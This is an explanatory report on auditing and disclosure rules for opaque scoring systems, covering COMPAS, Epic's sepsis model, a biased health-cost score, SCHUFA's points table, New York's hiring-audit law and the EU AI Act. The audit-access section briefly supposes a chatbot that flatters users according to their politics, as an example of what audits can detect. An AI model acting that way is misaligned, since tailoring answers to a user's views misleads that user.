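Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, discovered such an error after a parole board had turned him down. He could show that an answer was wrong, but not that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court had treated the chance to check inputs as an important safeguard, but this case shows that it can offer little protection. Openness does not prevent data errors, however. Rudin and colleagues also describe a California case in which someone mistyped a man's criminal history into a simple, public scoring system, and the man killed a bystander after a court released him before trial.

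Some institutions keep testing COMPAS. The University of New Mexico's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* follows up a 2020 validation at the same jail, because populations change and a tool's accuracy can change with them. In general, though, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) is right that buyers of secret scores cannot count on such tests.

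### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, built a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), reports an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own figures were between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert setting the researchers studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, but only 843 of them, about one in eight, had sepsis. Of those 843, only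 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so the alerts seldom identified a case that doctors had overlooked.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The definition matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the hospital later bills for sepsis. The model then appears to have predicted sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

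Later tests mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

Epic released a new version in 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. It had begun work in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, some months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the project. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

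| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alert set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time the independent results were at least roughly as good as Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. The new version is also harder to interpret, because it combines many decision trees, while the original was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum. Replacing a simple model with a more complicated one improved the predictions even though both were secret, which supports the argument for judging models by performance.

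The new model still has serious weaknesses. It took between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count. Many studies of such models count each patient once, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 when Wong and colleagues counted each hospital visit once, but 0.72 to 0.83 when they counted every prediction made during a stay. They did not measure whether the model saves lives.

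An audit can also be correct and lead to little change. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the hospital they studied, anyone scoring above the 97th percentile automatically became a candidate. The score did not use race. For nearly 50,000 patients, the researchers had the score, its input data, and records of each patient's later health and medical costs.

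Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26% more chronic illnesses. In a simulation that removed this gap, the proportion of patients above the cut-off who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers could find the cause because they knew the score predicted medical cost. It predicted cost well, since black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because black patients had less access to care. Sick patients who got little care had low costs, so they received low scores, as if they were healthy.

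When the researchers trained new models on the same data, black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 27% if it predicted chronic illness. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that combined health and cost predictions, which reduced the bias by 84%.

An explanation of an individual score would probably not have revealed this, even if it accurately told a patient that low past spending had lowered their score. A test of the developer's chosen measure would not have revealed it either, because the model did what its developer had trained it to do. The researchers needed the predicted quantity and an independent measure of health, but they did not need to follow the model's internal calculations.

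### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can see. The first category is access to query the system. The COMPAS and Epic studies relied on scores that real people had already received, so the table adds a row for such records.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains hidden |
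|---|---|---|
| Records of real scores and outcomes | How often the system is wrong in use, and for whom | Why, and what would have happened to people it turned away |
| Queries, or "black-box" access | How the output changes when one input changes | Rare failures, and whether the tested inputs resemble real ones |
| Documentation and data, or "outside-the-box" access | What the model predicts, whose records trained it, what the developer's own tests found | Whether the finished model behaves as described |
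| Model internals, or "white-box" access | Where the model is likely to fail, and what information it uses internally | Whether it works well for the people it judges |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system. Queries work on any kind of model, and the answers come from the system itself rather than from someone's description of it. For example, an auditor could send the invented lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's district. If the district changes the result, the lender would need to explain why.

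An audit that finds no faults proves less than one that does. Suppose the lender's 250-input model goes badly wrong for one applicant in 10,000. An auditor who tries 1,000 random applicants has less than a 10% chance of finding such a case, and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Someone with access to the model's internals can search for failures directly, using the gradient to find inputs that push the output the wrong way. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without removing the underlying fault.

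Access to a model's internals can also help show that the model lacks some piece of information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users according to their politics. Queries can show that it does so in certain conversations, but not that it never will. If an analyst cannot recover a user's politics from the model's internal state, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt to them. The lender's auditor could look for traces of an applicant's district in the same way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect, and most of their evidence concerns image and language models, which accept an almost unlimited variety of inputs. The lender's formula has only two inputs, so a few queries would reveal all of it.

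Companies have resisted deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. That is partly true for the three systems above, since a lack of source code was not what held the auditors back. But it is a poor argument for relying on queries alone, because the fault in the health score was in what its designers chose to predict.

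Developers also worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's computers, so the model never leaves those machines. Auditors could write the tests using a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. For the deepest access, auditors could work at the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Such confidential review makes trade secrecy a weak reason to refuse an audit altogether, although designing a remote system that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.

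### Buying a model that the buyer cannot inspect

Deployers often know little more than outside auditors do. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, cites the survey and adds that suppliers may refuse to explain their models even to independent validators.

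Supervisors disagree about what a bank should do when it cannot fully examine a model it has bought. US guidance from 2011 lets the bank rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the output changes. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available. The United Arab Emirates' central bank is stricter and considers a bought model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Applied literally, that rule would exclude most large language models, because even their developers do not fully understand them.

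However, a deployer has results for its own customers or patients, which the developer may lack. A hospital can run a new model in the background for some months, without showing doctors the alerts, and count how many cases it would have caught. A lender can compare scores with repayments. Before buying, either could insist that the contract state what the model predicts, whose data trained it, and when the developer will change it. None of this requires the developer to reveal the model's weights. ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) reports that the investigator behind the first Epic study went further and called for a better understanding of how such tools work inside.

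### Financial supervisors and waivers for opaque models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors should sometimes accept performance in place of a full explanation. Existing rules on model risk rarely mention explainability, but they imply it by requiring banks to understand, document and challenge their models. They also require more scrutiny of riskier models. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, so the models that are hardest to explain must be explained most thoroughly. Post-hoc explanation methods do not solve this, because their explanations can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading.

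The paper proposes letting a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its output, keep people in charge, and be ready to switch it off quickly. The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because underestimating those losses would make the bank less safe. Supervisors might allow opaque models only for certain kinds of loan, or set a minimum capital requirement that the model could not lower.

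Many credit models would fail this condition. On the German loan data discussed earlier, the best black box beat logistic regression by only about one percentage point, which is hardly an unambiguous advantage. The waiver also depends on who measures performance. If hospital regulators had granted the first Epic model a waiver based on the developer's figures, they would have approved a model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan.

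Supervisors have continued to issue guidance since. Canada's banking regulator, for example, completed a guideline on model risk in September 2025 that explicitly covers AI and takes effect in May 2027.

### Failures that outcomes reveal, and failures that they don't

The auditors in these cases used records of scores and outcomes, without relying on explanations of individual decisions. The records were enough to show that the first Epic model missed most sepsis cases, that COMPAS made different kinds of error for black and white defendants, and that two inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. The hard part was getting the records. ProPublica depended on a county's willingness or duty to release them, and the Michigan researchers worked for a hospital that used the model.

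Other questions required knowledge of the system. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know what the health score predicted to explain why it was biased and how to fix it. Rodríguez needed the formula to show that an error had mattered. The researchers who argued over whether COMPAS depends on race also needed the formula, and without it they can still only conjecture.

Outcome data is incomplete where a decision prevents the outcome. When a lender refuses a loan, for example, it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. The lender could fill this gap by making loans to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but opening the model would not fill it. If the lender made loans to 200 of these people and 120 repaid, it could estimate that about 60% of its refused applicants would have repaid, give or take 7 percentage points. It would also have 80 bad loans,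 which few lenders will accept unless a regulator asks them to.

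## Disclosure rules in practice: what organisations publish and what readers can use

Outside auditors need someone to release records, and a law can require this. A disclosure rule can still fail if organisations ignore it, or if they obey it but readers cannot use what they receive. It achieves most when an organisation changes the system as well as describing it. SCHUFA arguably did this when it published a new scoring table in 2026, after years of lawsuits about its secret one.

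### SCHUFA's table of twelve criteria

SCHUFA introduced the new score on 17 March 2026 and calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. SCHUFA's older scores drew on about 250 data points, according to Huertas's legal guide for lenders, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The new one uses twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999, with higher scores for better credit. Each criterion earns points, which anyone can add up.

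A partial list of the criteria from Expatica, a website for people living abroad, includes payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, how long they have lived at their current address, and recent applications for accounts and cards. The table is a real example of a published formula like the invented lender's, but with ten more inputs.

Payment defaults show how it works. SCHUFA publishes these points:

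| Payment record | Points | Loss compared with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 264 | 0 |
| Default still unpaid | SCHUFA calculates no score | – |
| Default just settled | 100 | 164 |
| Settled one year ago | 135 | 129 |
| Settled two years ago | 152 | 112 |

Suppose two people each earn 500 points on the other eleven criteria. The one with a clean record scores 764, and the one who has just settled a default scores 600. If nothing else changes, the second person's score rises to 635 after a year and 652 after two. SCHUFA deletes the entry three years after settlement, so the score then returns to 764.

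SCHUFA says that the influence of a settled default decreases over time, but the table shows that the decrease is uneven. The person recovers 35 points in the first year and 17 in the second, then 112 on the day SCHUFA deletes the entry. Someone who settled a default two years and ten months ago would therefore do better to wait two months before applying for a loan, if they can. A consumer group could also use the table to challenge the 112-point jump, since no borrower becomes that much safer overnight.

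People can also use the same page to challenge an entry. A company may report an unpaid bill only if, among other things, the customer has not disputed it and the company has sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks before the report. Someone who disputed the bill in time has grounds to have the entry removed, and can see that it is lowering their score by up to 164 points.

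SCHUFA also changed how it treats enquiries. Under the old scores, comparing several credit cards through an online portal triggered a separate enquiry for each card. Several enquiries within 28 days now count as one, and SCHUFA says it has cut the weight of enquiries to about 20%, from 40% in its score for banks. A company that has to publish its criteria has a reason to drop any that are hard to defend, although SCHUFA gives other reasons for the redesign, such as the growth since 2016 of comparison portals and very small loans.

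It is also unclear whether SCHUFA's reform was voluntary. SCHUFA says it was, but Huertas reports that commentators thought the Court of Justice had made greater openness unavoidable. The timing fits their view, since the reform followed the Court's 2023 and 2025 rulings and came eight months before Germany's new scoring law took effect.

Even professionals can misdescribe a public table. Huertas gives the scale as 0 to 999 and lists twelve criteria, which leave out time at the current address and include the consumer's age. Firms that copied this list into their letters to customers would misinform them about the formula.

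### Whether the simpler score predicts as well

According to Huertas, SCHUFA says the new score still predicts defaults very accurately and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. But the guide gives no error rates or comparison with the old scores. It warns lenders that twelve criteria may distinguish less finely between borrowers than 250 did, and advises them to check whether they need other data.

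The benchmarks on interpretable models and the two-input rule that matched COMPAS make it plausible that SCHUFA's simpler score lost little accuracy. This evidence is only indirect, because most of those comparisons gave the simple and complex models the same inputs, whereas SCHUFA simplified the formula and also discarded most of the inputs.

According to figures published by SCHUFA, 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class under its new score, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. These figures measure how similar the old and new scores are, not which is better. To find out, SCHUFA could take people who had the same old rating and compare how often those who rose and those who fell later defaulted. If those who fell default more often, the new score is separating people whom the old one wrongly grouped together. SCHUFA receives reports of defaults, so it should be able to make this comparison.

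How quickly lenders adopt the score is also weak evidence. SCHUFA reported that around 25% of the companies using its older industry scores had switched, but only eight of its 100 largest customers had. Large customers might be slow because they doubt the new score, or equally because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before changing.

### Complaints from people who could see the table

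*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reviews complaints that local advice centres received between March and May 2026. It is a qualitative study of unusually striking cases, and it warns that they do not show how common any problem is. SCHUFA's own figures suggest that many people had a reason to complain. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, and if 8% of them fell into a lower score class, that is more than five million people.

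Some people could not work out why their SCHUFA rating had dropped when their finances had not changed. One saw a rating fall from "excellent" to "acceptable" and could not tell which factors were responsible. Others asked SCHUFA and got a general description of the method. The published points table covers only the new score, and nobody outside SCHUFA can calculate why the old rating was higher because the company never published the old weights. SCHUFA correctly told people that the two scores are not comparable, but this did not explain the drop.

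Other people understood the criteria and rejected them. One, after learning that moving house can lower the score, asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A 22-year-old objected that the score counted ordinary facts about being young as risks. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. He could use the table to see where he lost the other 304 points, but it has no criterion for savings.

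To answer these complaints, SCHUFA would need to justify the points. It could show the default rate of people who have recently moved next to that of similar people who have not. It might have good figures, but the table gives only the number of points.

In the British regulator's experiment with invented credit decisions, people who saw the decision rule were less likely to object to a bad one. The German complainants did object to the rule, but this is consistent with the experiment because people who contact an advice centre are unlikely to be typical, and the complainants had their own credit at stake.

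Young people's complaint that the new SCHUFA score is unfair to them may be only partly justified. A consumer advice centre takes this view, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, which also reports that regional banks look at other factors as well. SCHUFA says the new score rises faster than the old one when people pay reliably, which should help those with only a short record.

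For another group, the public table made errors in their data more visible but no easier to correct. One person asked SCHUFA to change the date they had moved to their address, and SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that costs money. Another wrote in early April and had received no answer by early May.

vzbv also found that some consumers felt pressed to adapt their behaviour to the score. People who change bank or provider to save money said that it cost them points. If somebody keeps an expensive account for the sake of its age, they lose money, and lenders learn nothing new about whether they repay. This is the wasted effort that the gaming models predict, though here it comes from honest customers. Privacy law adds to the difficulty, because it can stop SCHUFA from counting a contract indefinitely after it ends. SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

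### The scores outside the table

SCHUFA's promise that people and companies will see the same score applies only to companies that use the new score. The bureau expected 25 of its 100 largest customers to have switched by the end of 2026, so most of them would still be using older scores, which remain available until the end of 2028. For these older scores, SCHUFA lists the types of data used, such as past defaults and use of credit, but not the points assigned to them. Someone could calculate a new score of 764, apply for a loan, and be turned down because of an older score whose weights they cannot see.

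*Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that found further SCHUFA products. According to the investigation, SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, which they request about 300 times a week, and some large customers can buy information from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new one merely replaces six industry scores.

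Lenders have a sound reason for wanting special scores. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) points out that a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. The article nevertheless argues that SCHUFA has damaged the trust it had begun to earn, and reports that the bureau plans more such scores. SCHUFA receives fewer than 16,000 requests a year for the mortgage score, which is few for a bureau of its size. But a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever apply for, and they cannot learn from the public table how this score works.

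SCHUFA could publish a separate table for mortgages. If it leaves each new product undisclosed, lenders may gradually rely less on the public score, even though it still reassures consumers.

Germany's new scoring law could prevent this. Parliament passed section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 17 April 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. It regulates which categories of data a score may use and what information people must receive, according to the federal government's reply to questions from members of parliament (Bundesregierung, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, 2026). SCHUFA now has to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026).

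The published table already goes further than that for the new score. The law matters more for the mortgage score, the older scores and competing bureaus. In June, vzbv still considered it an open question whether the law reliably covers every score that companies buy from outside. By early December, the law had been in force for only two weeks, which is too short to judge how bureaus apply it.

Nobody seems to know how often the underlying data is wrong, either. The federal government told parliament that it had no information on the number of faulty or unlawful entries, and referred to the data protection authorities of the German states. Before the law passed, vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* proposed requiring bureaus to tell people whenever a company reports a payment default against them. That would address errors more directly than publishing weights, because people who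 learn of a false entry immediately can correct it before applying for anything.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and plays a large part in the decision. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

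The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35/50 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated anything under 0.80 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

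For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The 95% did not necessarily break the law. Employers need an audit only if they use a covered tool, and the city's definition lets them argue that their tool is not covered because a person makes the real decision. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

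The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department that enforces the law had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

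Relying on complaints was a particularly poor way to enforce this law because applicants usually learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice. When an employer doesn't give the required notice, applicants are unlikely to know they have a reason to complain.

An applicant who does find an audit may get little from it. The impact ratios could help a researcher or a lawyer look for discrimination, but they do not show why the tool rejected a particular person or whether it accurately predicts who will do the job well. The auditor may also have pooled data from several employers that use the same tool, in which case the ratios do not describe any single employer.

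### Public registers and the transparency of large models

Public registers are meant to tell citizens which systems their government uses. In Britain, a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard describes what a tool does, why the organisation uses it, what data it needs and how staff oversee it. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish these records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 on the website in January 2025. More have appeared since. The standard is government policy and carries no statutory penalty.

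The Netherlands opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after the SyRI judgment and a scandal over childcare benefits. In October 2024 the Dutch Court of Audit asked 70 government bodies about their AI systems. They reported 433, of which 5%, or about 22, were in the register. Some of the others were still experiments, which partly explains the gap. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, so register entries for those systems could not have included a risk assessment.

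The Court of Audit could calculate that percentage because it had the power to ask how many systems existed. The British figure comes without such a total, so the 33 records might cover most of the relevant tools or a small fraction of them. To know whether a register is working, a government needs an inventory to compare it with.

Even a complete register would be of limited use to someone a system had judged. Residents of the selected districts could have learned from an entry for SyRI that the system existed, and journalists would have had a reason to investigate. But the entry would not have shown which residents the system had flagged.

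Many deployers now build their systems on large general-purpose models, so what they can tell the people affected depends partly on what the model's developer discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release.

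Part of the fall comes from changes in the 2025 edition, which introduced new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also awards points for disclosing a fact whether or not a deployer would need it, so a lender should check the indicators relevant to its own duties rather than choose a model by its total score. If the developer discloses nothing about the training data, for instance, the lender can't tell a regulator whose records influenced the model.

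IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. Because IBM's business differs from those of other developers, its score does not show that they could do the same without drawbacks. Publicity is the index's only means of persuading them to disclose more.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the lender used a credit score from a bureau, other rules require it to disclose the score and the main factors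 behind it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons when they deny credit. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but this duty still applies because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

The notice can still be very brief. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. It also says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The invented lender could comply by writing "length of credit history" and "missed payment". The refused applicant would know which records to check, but not that eight years of credit history would have been enough.

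Lenders can also choose how to pick the principal reasons. The commentary accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, and it equally accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant's six years of history counted in their favour, so the notice would mention only the missed payment. Now suppose applicants who just pass have seven years of history on average and two missed payments between every three people:

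- history: 20 × (6 − 7) = −20
- missed payments: −60 × (1 − 2/3) = −20.

The two factors matter equally by this comparison, and the notice would list both. The lender complies with the rule either way, but the applicant can learn from only one of the notices that a longer history would help. Regulators could easily fix this by requiring lenders to use the second comparison and state what would have been enough for approval.

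The notice has a major advantage over the New York hiring law because lenders send it to everyone they refuse, so applicants don't have to search a website or suspect that an algorithm was involved.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires different information for different readers. According to Nannini, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski reads European data protection law in a similar way. Under what she calls "qualified transparency", individuals receive meaningful information about a decision, while regulators and expert third parties get deeper access. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect financial fraud.

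A developer of such a system must give deployers instructions that state its purpose, accuracy and known risks, and explain how to interpret its output. Deployers must tell people that they are using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Someone who suffers a serious adverse decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides one, as the GDPR often does for refused credit applicants.

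The AI Act's right could matter most where a person makes the final decision. The GDPR provision that CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court of Justice reads this broadly. Under the AI Act, it is enough that the deployer based its decision on the system's output.

Inspectors can see much more, including the developer's documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Everyone who handles this material must protect trade secrets, which limits what inspectors may pass on. But a developer cannot refuse an inspection on grounds of trade secrecy alone.

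The main duties were due to apply from August 2026, the date that Huertas gives. Amendments in 2026 postponed them:

| Part of the Act | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality duties of the authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

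It is less clear when the right to an explanation takes effect. The right is in a different chapter from the duties that the amendments postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An applicant who invoked the right before December 2027 would probably have to argue that it already applied.

Older systems have a further exemption. If a private lender puts a credit model into service before the duties begin, the duties will apply only once somebody significantly changes the model's design. A lender could therefore keep an opaque model for years. However, lenders usually retrain their models as borrowers change, which may lead to disputes about which changes are significant.

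A very simple score may also fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers a points table derived from statistics about past borrowers. If it does, lenders will have a reason to replace complicated models with tables that applicants can read, but lenders who do so will not have to provide the instructions or explanations the Act requires.
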